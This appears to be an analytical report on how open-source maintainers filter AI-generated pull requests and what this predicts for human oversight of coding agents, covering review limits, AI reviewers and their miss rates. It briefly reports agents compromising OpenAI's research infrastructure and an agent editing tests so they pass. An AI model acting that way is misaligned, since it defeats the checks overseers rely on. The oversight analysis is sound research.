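The simplest filter is to refuse all outside code. In January 2026 Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing software tldraw, announced that the project would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders. According to RedMonk, Ruiz had used AI to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which were wrong. Outsiders then gave these issues to their own AI tools, which wrote pull requests based on the mistakes. Ruiz also asked why he would want code from other people if writing it was now the easy part. He said the rule would last only until GitHub offered better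 tools for managing contributions.

PocketBase, a database server for small applications, also restricted pull requests to existing collaborators. But a rule quoted by Hora and colleagues lets anyone open an issue with a link to their own modified copy of the code. The maintainers can then use a good fix without reviewing every change that arrives.

A project that closes itself to outsiders may receive only slightly less code at first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an older study in which casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. The larger loss may come later, because some of those people would have become regular contributors.

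Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, restricts AI-written contributions without banning them. In August 2025 its developer, Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose any use of AI. In January 2026 he limited AI-written contributions from anyone other than maintainers to issues that maintainers had already accepted, and said that anyone who submitted bad AI-generated code would be permanently banned. He called the new rule "an anti-idiot stance" rather than an anti-AI one, and he and many other Ghostty maintainers use AI themselves.

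Ghostty also publishes the names of people it has banned in this way, and other projects can use the list. Vouch, Hashimoto's tool for admitting contributors whom a trusted member endorses, lets projects share those endorsements. Good contributors then don't have to prove themselves again to each project. But if one project bans someone by mistake, many others could too, and a newcomer who knows nobody must find a sponsor before a maintainer will read their work.

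Some organisations close temporarily. The OpenJS Foundation, which issues CVEs for many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, after curl's July break. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that the team watched for emergencies but saw none, and received slightly fewer reports than usual. September was still the foundation's busiest month so far, with 34 published CVEs, all from before the break. The volunteers rested, but there is little sign that the pause reduced the underlying workload.

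### How many submissions at once

In June 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit the number of pull requests that each outsider can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must close one or have one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by someone's AI agent count towards that person's limit. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* describes a later change that lets an organisation set one limit for all its repositories.

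A limit on how many pull requests each contributor can have open automatically slows submissions when reviewers fall behind. If each person can have two open at once and a decision takes four days, nobody can submit more than one every two days on average. If decisions slow to eight days, that falls to one every four days. Even a prolific contributor therefore can't make the queue grow indefinitely.

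Limiting how many pull requests each person can have open in a project doesn't stop a large number of people from submitting one each, and most of the accounts in Raskin and colleagues' study had sent only one flagged pull request. Maintainers also closed many of those pull requests within hours, after which the sender could open another. Someone who sends one pull request to each of hundreds of projects never reaches the limit. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across repositories.

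The evidence that pull request limits help is anecdotal so far. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says enthusiastic users used to send many pull requests that needed almost the same review, and that limits keep the number manageable without shutting these people out. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, says the limits have made his team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose these comments for its own announcement, and they include no counts from before and after the limits.

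Under a submission limit, an outsider with several sound, unrelated fixes has to hold some back. Jaeger, a tool for finding faults in large software systems, limits only new contributors, while curl's limit of two applies to everyone. Jaeger's rule is easier on contributors the maintainers already trust but harder on skilled newcomers.

### What contributors must disclose

Disclosure rules are meant to help reviewers decide how carefully to check a change. The Linux kernel asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to patches made with AI, and a person must sign off on each patch and take legal responsibility for it. According to Hora and colleagues, the kernel's developers dropped a requirement to name the model because they wanted to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

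Other projects' rules conflict with the kernel's and with each other. The maintainers of FreeCAD, a design program, want contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request and in each commit. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to remove any tag that credits an AI tool as co-author and to take full ownership of every line. Some coding agents add such tags automatically, so a contributor who works on both projects has to keep changing the agent's settings.

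Written rules may encourage disclosure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study in which projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policy may not have caused all of this, since projects that write one may already pay more attention to reviews.

Disclosure depends on honesty. Raskin and colleagues studied flagged pull requests and found that few of the people who submitted them had disclosed any AI use. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, promises not to penalise AI use but rejects pull requests if its maintainers suspect that someone has hidden it. Someone wrongly suspected may be unable to prove that they wrote all their code by hand. Even honest disclosure may change little, since it didn't affect engineers' ratings of code in the experiment by Butler and colleagues.

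### Outright bans

Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that such code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. Language models sometimes reproduce code from their training data. NetBSD lets people reuse its code with very few conditions, so it could not safely include code copied from a project with a stricter licence.

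RedMonk describes the enforcement of these bans as "largely symbolic", because maintainers increasingly can't tell AI-written code from human code. A ban can therefore keep out honest people who used AI carefully while admitting those who disguised its output. It may still discourage some careless contributors, and it makes the project's expectations clear.

The maintainers of the programming language Zig, who ban AI-generated contributions, also moved the project from GitHub to Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative. They expected fewer violations of the ban there because GitHub promotes its AI tools so heavily. Codeberg has also banned AI-generated contributions, according to Raskin and colleagues. However, contributors must learn a new site after such a move, and some may not follow the project there.

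### Asking for an explanation or proof

Many projects want contributors to do more of the work before a maintainer gets involved. PyTorch requires each pull request to address an issue that is ready to be worked on. A maintainer can then reject an unwanted idea by reading a short description instead of thousands of lines of code, though this moves some of the work to the issue tracker. Kornia, an image-processing library, requires contributors to paste in their own test results. Anyone reporting a security flaw in llama.cpp must supply a working demonstration.

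Yang and colleagues point out that stricter demands for evidence can filter out weak but useful leads. A user may notice suspicious behaviour without knowing how to exploit it. These demands don't always save maintainers much time either, because AI can invent test results, as the curl team found with a fabricated debugger session. Evidence saves time mainly when checking it is much quicker than repeating the contributor's work.

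Explanations are harder to check automatically. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking contributors why the change is necessary, how it works and which alternatives they tried. Someone who has done the work can answer quickly, but it's hard to answer personally for hundreds of generated changes. An agent might be able to answer instead, and Afroz and colleagues want research on how soon agents will learn to pass such checks.

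Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs, has a much easier check. Its maintainers label submissions that appear to be fully automated and close them after three days unless a person responds. This takes them almost no time, but a contributor who is away for a long weekend could have a good pull request closed.

### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests take little effort to run and can reject broken code before a person sees it, although someone has to write and maintain them. They still leave a lot for people to judge. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. AI can also write tests that pass without checking anything useful. The maintainers of Flink, a data-processing system, close pull requests without review if they look AI-generated and unrefined, and they list "tests that do not exercise the change"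 as one warning sign.

An AI reviewer can catch some of what the tests miss, but it also accepts many wrong changes. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that language models are "very poor at detecting other LLMs". Projects may also come to rely on an AI review as more than a first filter. According to *CodeReviewBench* (2026), no person other than the author commented after the bot's review in 83.8% of 518,000 merged pull requests, though some people may have read and approved the code without commenting.

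Some projects try to influence agents before the agents submit anything. JabRef, a program for managing academic references, has a file instructing agents not to write entire pull requests or submit changes automatically. Reviewers don't have to do any work, but the file helps only if agents read and obey it.

### Deciding what deserves a full review

Maintainers still have to decide how much time to give contributions that pass the other filters. Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against slop in projects' policies. The most common, appearing 91 times, was to close pull requests after little or no review. Another 39 were bans on individual users, and 26 were rules against fully autonomous agents.

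ezyang recommends giving an unknown contributor one chance, after which they must do something more demanding to earn further attention. If a pull request is confusing, the maintainer should return it to the author for a better explanation instead of trying to work it out. If the idea is good and only routine corrections remain, the maintainer can take over the pull request, have an AI agent finish it and credit the original author.

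Taking over a contribution avoids long waits for replies, but the author loses a chance to learn from making the corrections. ezyang acknowledges that these rules are hard on beginners, but argues that beginners can now get endless, patient help from AI.

### How many good submissions a filter loses

These filters can reject good contributions. Suppose a project receives 200 submissions in a month, of which 50 are poor. A filter closes 40 of the poor ones and 15 of the 150 good ones. Maintainers then have 145 submissions to read, 27.5% fewer than before, and only about 7% of those are poor. But 15 of the 55 submissions the filter closes, or 27%, are good.

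If the maintainers had time to read all 200, the filter would save them some work but reject 15 good submissions. If they had time to read only 145, they might pick them at random without the filter and read about 109 good ones, whereas with the filter they would read 135 good ones. An overloaded project can therefore benefit from a filter that makes many mistakes.

Newcomers may still lose out. If they sent 30 of the good submissions, and all 15 good submissions turned away by mistake were theirs, they would lose half their good work, while established contributors would lose none. If the maintainers had instead read 145 submissions chosen at random, newcomers would have lost only about eight good ones.

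The proportion of mistakes also depends on how many submissions are poor. The filter in this example closes 80% of poor submissions and 10% of good ones. The table shows the results at those rates for different mixes of 200 submissions.

| Poor submissions received | Poor ones closed | Good ones closed | Share of closures that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | 5 | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 15 | 27% |
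| 10 | 8 | 19 | 70% |

A filter that works well when most submissions are worthless can do more harm than good when most are valid. Curl's reports made that shift within a few months, so a project that never revisits its rules could end up rejecting mainly good work. Maintainers could guard against this by rechecking a small random sample of closed submissions. If they rechecked ten of the 55 closures in the example, they would find two or three mistakes on average.

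They probably won't learn about these mistakes from complaints, since the senders in Raskin and colleagues' study rarely protested. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a survey in which about 30% of contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. At that rate, four or five of the 15 people in the example might give up.

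### Judging the sender or the work

Some filters are based on the age of the sender's account, their previous contributions or an endorsement from someone trusted. These checks are quick because nobody has to read the submission. GitHub plans to automatically let contributors exceed a project's limit if they have an older account, belong to the right organisation or have already had a pull request merged there.

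However, maintainers can learn little about a careful newcomer from the sender's history, and a patient attacker can build a good history, perhaps with an AI agent doing most of the work. Information about the sender can also bias decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that found acceptance patterns differed depending on whether a contributor's gender was identifiable.

Judging the work itself is fairer to newcomers but takes much longer, and a polished appearance is no longer good evidence of quality. Reviewers can also consider how a contributor behaves during the review. In the same paper's survey of 239 people with code review experience, respondents said that newcomers could earn credibility by taking part visibly in the current review, and that this mattered more than reputation alone. They looked for signs such as a clear purpose, evidence of testing, prompt answers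 and a willingness to look after the code later. Their answers were partly about imagined cases, so busy reviewers may rely on reputation more than they say.

Projects can use a contributor's history to decide how many pull requests they may have open, and the work itself to decide what to merge. A newcomer limited to one open pull request still gets it reviewed, whereas a newcomer who needs an endorsement first may never get a review. This works only if the project has time to review one pull request from each newcomer. A project that receives hundreds of pull requests from newcomers a week may have to ask more of them before it reads any code.

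### Which remedies practitioners prefer

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how to cope with AI-generated contributions, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each of 11 remedies. The researchers used the interviews to estimate how much effort each remedy would take.

| Remedy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and checks | Low | 73% |
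| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by the sender's behaviour | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
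| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Verify identity or require an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share triage among more people | High | 34% |

All four high-effort remedies had less than 50% support. The least popular was the only one that would bring in more people to sort submissions, perhaps because an overloaded project would first have to find and train them. The ratings show which remedies people are willing to try, not which ones work, and a remedy could be popular mainly because it is easy.

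Maintainers also differ on what counts as a good result. One told the researchers that their educational project was extremely lenient about AI. Closing beginners' clumsy pull requests might save time there, but it would defeat the project's purpose.

Afroz and colleagues warn that when a project turns newcomers away to save time, fewer of them go on to become maintainers. A few years later, the project would have fewer reviewers and have to turn away even more people. Projects are already turning newcomers away, but the later loss of maintainers is a prediction. A project might avoid that loss by recruiting in other ways, such as inviting people who write useful issues or help other users.

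### Checking findings before sending them

People who find flaws can also do more of the work themselves before they contact a project. Wolf and Cochran describe a pilot called Codename MDASH in which GitHub and Microsoft did this. A Microsoft AI model scanned six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it. The scans produced thousands of raw findings, but maintainers received only 99 reports.

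By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News. Maintainers may also have accepted some of the other 44 reports but not yet written fixes.

The pilot probably saved the maintainers a lot of time. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that speed, 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours to read, while 99 reports would take at most 99 hours. The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. Even if all seven worked full-time on both days for every project, they would have worked about 670 hours in total. The checking may therefore have reduced the total work as well as shifting some of it from the maintainers to the researchers.

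The share of flaws fixed is far higher than the 12% for Anthropic's reports in November. But all six projects had received support from a GitHub security fund, so their maintainers may have been better prepared than most. Anthropic also sent reports to 680 projects, which the Microsoft team would need more than five years to check at two days each.

Careful reporting had produced good results before. GitHub (2023) found that maintainers fixed 96% of the flaws its security team reported, compared with an average of 80% for the reports in its public database. Those projects often had much longer to respond than the ones in the MDASH pilot. OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale* describes a team that sent 168 bug reports, some with fixes, in four months of 2023. Maintainers had accepted about 45% of the reports when the team published its results.

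Even when a report is well checked, maintainers themselves have to decide whether the fix suits the project, test it with the rest of the code and publish a release. In mid-November, 41 of the 55 fixes from the pilot were still waiting for a release. A Netty maintainer said the difficulty was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

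### Paying maintainers

Funding can give maintainers more of that time. GitHub's security fund offers each project $10,000, three weeks of security training, an AI coding assistant and $100,000 of credit for Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. At an illustrative rate of $50 an hour, $10,000 pays for 200 hours of a maintainer's time, or five weeks of full-time work. That could clear a backlog, but it wouldn't support a maintainer if the excess contributions continued for years.

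Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, have funded Alpha-Omega, a programme that pays for security work on open-source projects. In a statement published by OpenSSF, Mark Ryland of AWS says the company will increase its investment, partly to give maintainers the tools and expertise they need to handle AI-generated security reports. He credits earlier funding with concrete results, including critical fixes to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and PyPI, the main library of Python packages, though these examples come from a funder.

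The companies that provide this money sell AI tools that people use to write code and find flaws, and they also depend on open-source software, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of the resulting review work. But a grant adds review time only if someone qualified has hours to spare. A volunteer with a full-time job may have to turn the money down, and a newly hired reviewer may need months to learn the code. Funding will probably help soonest where an experienced maintainer already wants to spend more time on the project but can't afford to.

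## What this predicts about human oversight of AI agents

Companies that use AI agents have a problem much like the maintainers', because agents can produce work faster than people can check it. Human oversight here means a person examines what an agent has done and can correct or refuse it. If scarce attention affects all reviewers the same way, patterns from open source should also appear inside these companies. The table gives four predictions, the experience behind each, and what would refute it.

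| Prediction | Experience in open source | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| As agents improve, the bottleneck moves from spotting junk to judging valid work | Curl's invented reports almost disappeared, but its workload grew | Better agents leave reviewers with less work, or junk still takes up most of their time |
| Reviewers rely more on who sent something | Many projects give known contributors easier access | Reviewers check equally risky changes equally closely, whoever sent them |
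| People keep only the most serious cases | Curl kept its private process for serious flaws and moved minor ones into the open | People review the same share of changes as volume grows, or skip dangerous changes as readily as trivial ones |
| People explain their decisions less often | Some maintainers close slop without giving a reason | People give reasons as often as before while volume grows |

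### How much work agents now produce

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase overstates the gain in productivity, but people or software still have to check the extra code.

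Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who released 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A colleague who spent half an hour on each would need more than 24 hours to review them all.

By mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026).

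The most detailed figures come from the .NET runtime project, where Microsoft tried out Copilot's coding agent between May 2025 and March 2026. Only people with maintainers' rights could launch the agent, and they requested 878 pull requests from it, 14% of the project's total. Microsoft was therefore reviewing its own agent's work, though in public because the project is open source.

### Correct work that waits for a reviewer

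In January 2026 Stephen Toub, a .NET developer at Microsoft, started nine pull requests from his phone during a flight. Each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, or roughly five to nine hours of work for his colleagues in total. Toub wrote that the bottleneck had moved to review. A week later three of the pull requests were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't reached them, even though he kept reminding people. The team eventually merged seven of the nine.

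The project's totals show the same pattern. By late March the team had merged 535 of the agent's pull requests and closed 253. Only 41 of the closed ones, about 5% of all those merged or closed, were closed because the agent had taken the wrong approach. Another 112 expired because nobody reviewed them within 30 days. An AI model sorted the closed pull requests into these categories. Nobody knows how many of the 112 were correct, and some were probably drafts their requesters no longer wanted.

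Anthropic also describes human review as a new bottleneck, as does Lines in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, which reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones. But the low merge rate could be due to slow reviewers or poor code.

Agents also still fail at many longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of the share of research tasks that agents completed without help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In most of these tasks, the agent failed or needed a person's help. The prediction fits small, well-defined changes better than long projects, where people probably still spend a lot of time on work that has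 gone wrong.

### Whether the sender matters

In the .NET runtime, the agent's merged pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for human ones. Reviewers may have been warier of the agent, but people also kept the most complex work for themselves, so the two groups of changes differed in complexity.

The team commented far less on the same agent's work in another project, a C# toolkit for connecting AI models to other software. Reviewers there wrote about 0.4 comments per 100 changed lines, compared with 3.7 in the runtime, although some of the same engineers worked on both. The toolkit is small and began in 2025, while the runtime has millions of lines and decades of history. Reviewers seem to have responded more to the codebase being changed than to the agent's identity, which counts against the prediction.

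Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 merged pull requests from agents in May and June 2026. People had reviewed 87.5% of those from Cursor and 33.3% of those from Claude Code. Reviewers might trust one agent more than the other, or the two agents' users might work on different kinds of projects. Each percentage is based on a small number of pull requests.

Butler and colleagues ran a fair test at Microsoft by giving reviewers the same change under different names. The author's seniority affected ratings, but a statement about AI use did not. Reviewers may therefore rely more on the reputation of whoever launched the agent than on the agent's, but nobody has tested this with agents that work alone.

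### Which changes people still read

People have stopped reviewing some changes. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has data on 22,000 developers. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) compares each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Median review time was about five times as long in the high-use period. *The AI code quality mirage* (Faros, 2026) has newer figures.

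| Change with heavier AI use | Data to March 2026 | Latest data, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |

These are relative changes, and Faros doesn't give the starting levels. If a team had merged 10% of its pull requests without review, a 76.3% rise would bring the share to about 18%.

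Monthly incidents, which are failures in software already in use, rose by 125.4% in the latest data, much more than incidents per pull request. The two figures suggest that teams merged about twice as many pull requests, and that most of the additional incidents came from the larger number of changes rather than from riskier changes. This estimate is rough because the figures may cover different sets of companies.

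It is less clear that people still review the most serious changes themselves. Pull requests grew while review became rarer, and Faros believes that larger changes are among those that skip it. In a New Relic survey of 200 technology leaders cited by Faros, 62% said their teams often release AI-written code without checking every line. But 94% considered AI-written code better than human code at the point of review, so some teams may skip checks because they trust the code rather than because they lack time.

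One team at OpenAI did what the prediction describes. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) explains how three engineers, later seven, built a product through about 1,500 pull requests, with agents writing all the code. Human review is optional. Agents review nearly everything and call in a person only when a task needs human judgement. Lopopolo argues that at this pace "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Mistakes also did limited harm because the product's users were hundreds of people inside OpenAI and a few outside testers.

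The .NET team still has people review every pull request from the agent before merging it, because a fault could affect millions of developers. The prediction may therefore fail in projects where almost any change could have serious consequences.

If people read only the serious cases, something else has to select them. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, 20 of them dangerous, and an agent sends people 90% of the dangerous changes and 5% of the rest. People then read 67 changes instead of 1,000, but two dangerous changes are merged without human review. If people also read 50 of the other changes at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing either of those two.

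### Who writes the explanations

Of the agent's 535 merged pull requests in the .NET runtime, only 12 (about 2%) had no written comments, compared with 56 (about 16%) of the 343 that the team had closed without merging or left open. Some of those 56 probably contained nothing to discuss, because the agent occasionally produced no code. Still, the team was more likely to leave no comment on work it didn't merge, much as other maintainers close slop without giving a reason.

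Microsoft doesn't report comment counts by month, so it isn't clear whether explanations became rarer as the agent's output grew. Explanations did become rarer at the company He and colleagues studied, where the share of merged pull requests with a written human comment fell by more than half.

Agents can also write explanations. On Lopopolo's team, they write review comments and reply to them, so the record of a decision may become longer while people contribute less to it. The team also turns people's comments into documentation and automated checks. A person then explains a rule once and software applies it to every later change, but people may not notice when the rule doesn't suit a particular case. The prediction is therefore plausible only for explanations that people write about individual decisions.

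### Where companies differ from open-source projects

A company can slow its own agents. After OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. An open-source maintainer can refuse contributions, as curl did that same month, but can't stop strangers from producing them.

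Limiting one AI agent's pull requests could just increase another's if engineers switched agents. Something similar happened in August, when OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the affected training work fell by 59.2%, but other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Companies can also pay people to review. In the .NET runtime, the number of people commenting on the agent's pull requests grew from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026, but ten reviewers wrote 61% of the comments. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent's output would drop sharply if those people burned out. Companies can add paid reviewers quickly, but new reviewers need much longer to learn the code as well as those ten know it.

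A company's other advantage is that it can set standards before an agent starts. At first the .NET team gave the agent no instructions and unknowingly blocked it from downloading what it needed to build the code. The team merged 38% of the early pull requests that had an outcome. That share rose to 69% after the team fixed the access and wrote down how to build and test the project. The early figure covers very few pull requests, and the team also learned to choose more suitable tasks, so better preparation may not explain the whole improvement. Maintainers can publish instructions too, but strangers and their agents don't have to follow them.

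Companies therefore have much better conditions for review, so a failure to keep up there would be stronger evidence of a general problem than a failure at a volunteer project. The nine pull requests Toub started on a flight show that colleagues can still overload each other. He knew the code, chose sensible tasks and had good intentions, but starting the pull requests took him far less time than reviewing them took other people.

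### Competition and the time spent on review

Companies could slow their agents but probably won't, because competition rewards higher output. This pressure grows when agents write code faster, because cutting review time then raises output more. Suppose a change takes a person six hours to write and four to review. Halving the review time lets a team deliver 25% more changes. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour of a person's time, review takes up most of what remains, and halving it lets the team deliver 80% more.

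AI companies acknowledge the pressure. Anthropic says it would slow or pause development of its most advanced models if its main competitors verifiably did the same, but that one laboratory stopping alone would mainly change who was in the lead. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). These statements are about AI development as a whole, but a company that fears falling behind has the same reason to rush its code reviews.

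Faults also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company that skips two hours of review loses time overall if the extra faults take more than two hours, on average, to fix. For a product with a few hundred internal users, skipping review may well be worthwhile. Microsoft considers any reduction in the quality of .NET unacceptable, and would lose customers' trust if quality fell. The risk from skipping review is greatest where other people bear most of the harm, or where a fault takes so long to appear that nobody connects it with the missing review.

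### A proof that nobody had to read

The strongest counterargument to all four predictions is that machines can also do the checking. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He made the 17-million-line proof with Claude. At an illustrative 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 17 working years to read it.

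Nobody had to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, certified the proof as correct.

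*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several separate checkers accepted the proof. Experts had already examined the statement, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge released anything.

When checking is this exact, the author's reputation is irrelevant, volume hardly matters, and people don't have to choose which parts to read. They still have to judge whether the statement means what it should. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the results, including some on a more general form of the hypothesis. In two of those lines, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false, and a checker can't tell which version mathematicians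 intended.

A correct proof can also leave people without an explanation. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete written explanation for human readers. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem in the meantime, but a maintainer who merges code that nobody understands may be unable to repair it when something around it changes.

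### Why most software lacks an exact specification

A specification describes what a program should do. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a few lines and hasn't changed since 1859, but most programs have thousands of intended behaviours, some of them conflicting, spread across documentation, tests, old discussions and people's memories.

In one of Toub's experiments, an issue asked for .NET to reject certain unusual search patterns that it had always accepted. The agent made the change cleanly and edited the existing tests so that they passed. When Toub reviewed those edits, he realised that the old tests recorded a deliberate design decision, and he closed both the pull request and the issue. Checking only that the agent had done exactly what the issue asked could not have revealed that the request itself was a mistake.

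Agents can also write specifications and tests, but people have to review those. Microsoft warns that its agent sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as correct behaviour. Such a test gives false confidence and will later make a proper fix look like an error. About two-thirds of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests were tests, so reviewers have a lot of test code to check.

Clear specifications seem to help. The C# toolkit mostly implements a published standard, and the team merged 77% of the agent's pull requests there, compared with 68% in the runtime. The median pull request took 17 hours, compared with 50 in the runtime. The toolkit is also much smaller and newer, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the standard.

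Developers can also prove properties of the most important parts of a program. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers modeled Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They then gave the model and the real program the same inputs and compared the results. The proof covers only the model, and the tests might miss a case where the real program behaves differently. But a reviewer no longer has to work out by hand whether the design allows access it should refuse.

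ezyang suggests investing in automated verifiers for software that nobody needs to understand. This could suit a disposable tool with a clear purpose. A widely used library has to satisfy people who want different things, and someone must decide between them.

### Using AI to oversee AI

Most changes will not come with a proof that they are correct, so the practical alternative to human review is a second AI system that reads the code and gives an opinion. The main argument for this is that the system can read every pull request, including those no person would open, and would catch some faults in them even if it missed half.

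Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, in code that skilled engineers had written. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

AI may also help find better methods of oversight. Anthropic gave Claude agents the open research problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a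 week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

That is an impressive result on a well-defined task. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic releases. Reviewers at work often have no scoring rule, and they may need to notice that the goal was wrong.

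One argument against relying on AI overseers is that they make mistakes. In tests by Shen and colleagues, even the best setting accepted 45% of wrong changes, and different models often missed the same ones. Better reviewers may not help much if agents' output grows just as quickly. A reviewer that misses 20% of 2,000 faulty changes lets 400 through, the same number as one that misses 40% of 1,000. OpenAI also warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

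Companies may find it hard to notice when an AI overseer is failing, because they increasingly also use AI to measure results. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions at Anthropic have succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate its agents' success on research tasks. This is a reasonable way to handle thousands of sessions, but if the judge and the agent share a misunderstanding, the measured success rates will be too high.

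The case for adding an AI reviewer as an extra check is therefore much stronger than the case for replacing a person with one. The .NET team uses an AI reviewer on every pull request and still has people review the agent's work. Lopopolo's team handed nearly all its reviewing to agents. Its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they gave most of that job to agents too. Lopopolo doesn't publish a fault rate and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

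A company that wants to hand over most of its reviewing to AI could have people recheck a random sample of the changes the AI approved. If 1% of approved changes contained a serious fault, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if people caught only half of the faults they saw, roughly what experienced developers managed in experiments with planted defects, the company would need a sample of about 600 for the same chance of catching one.
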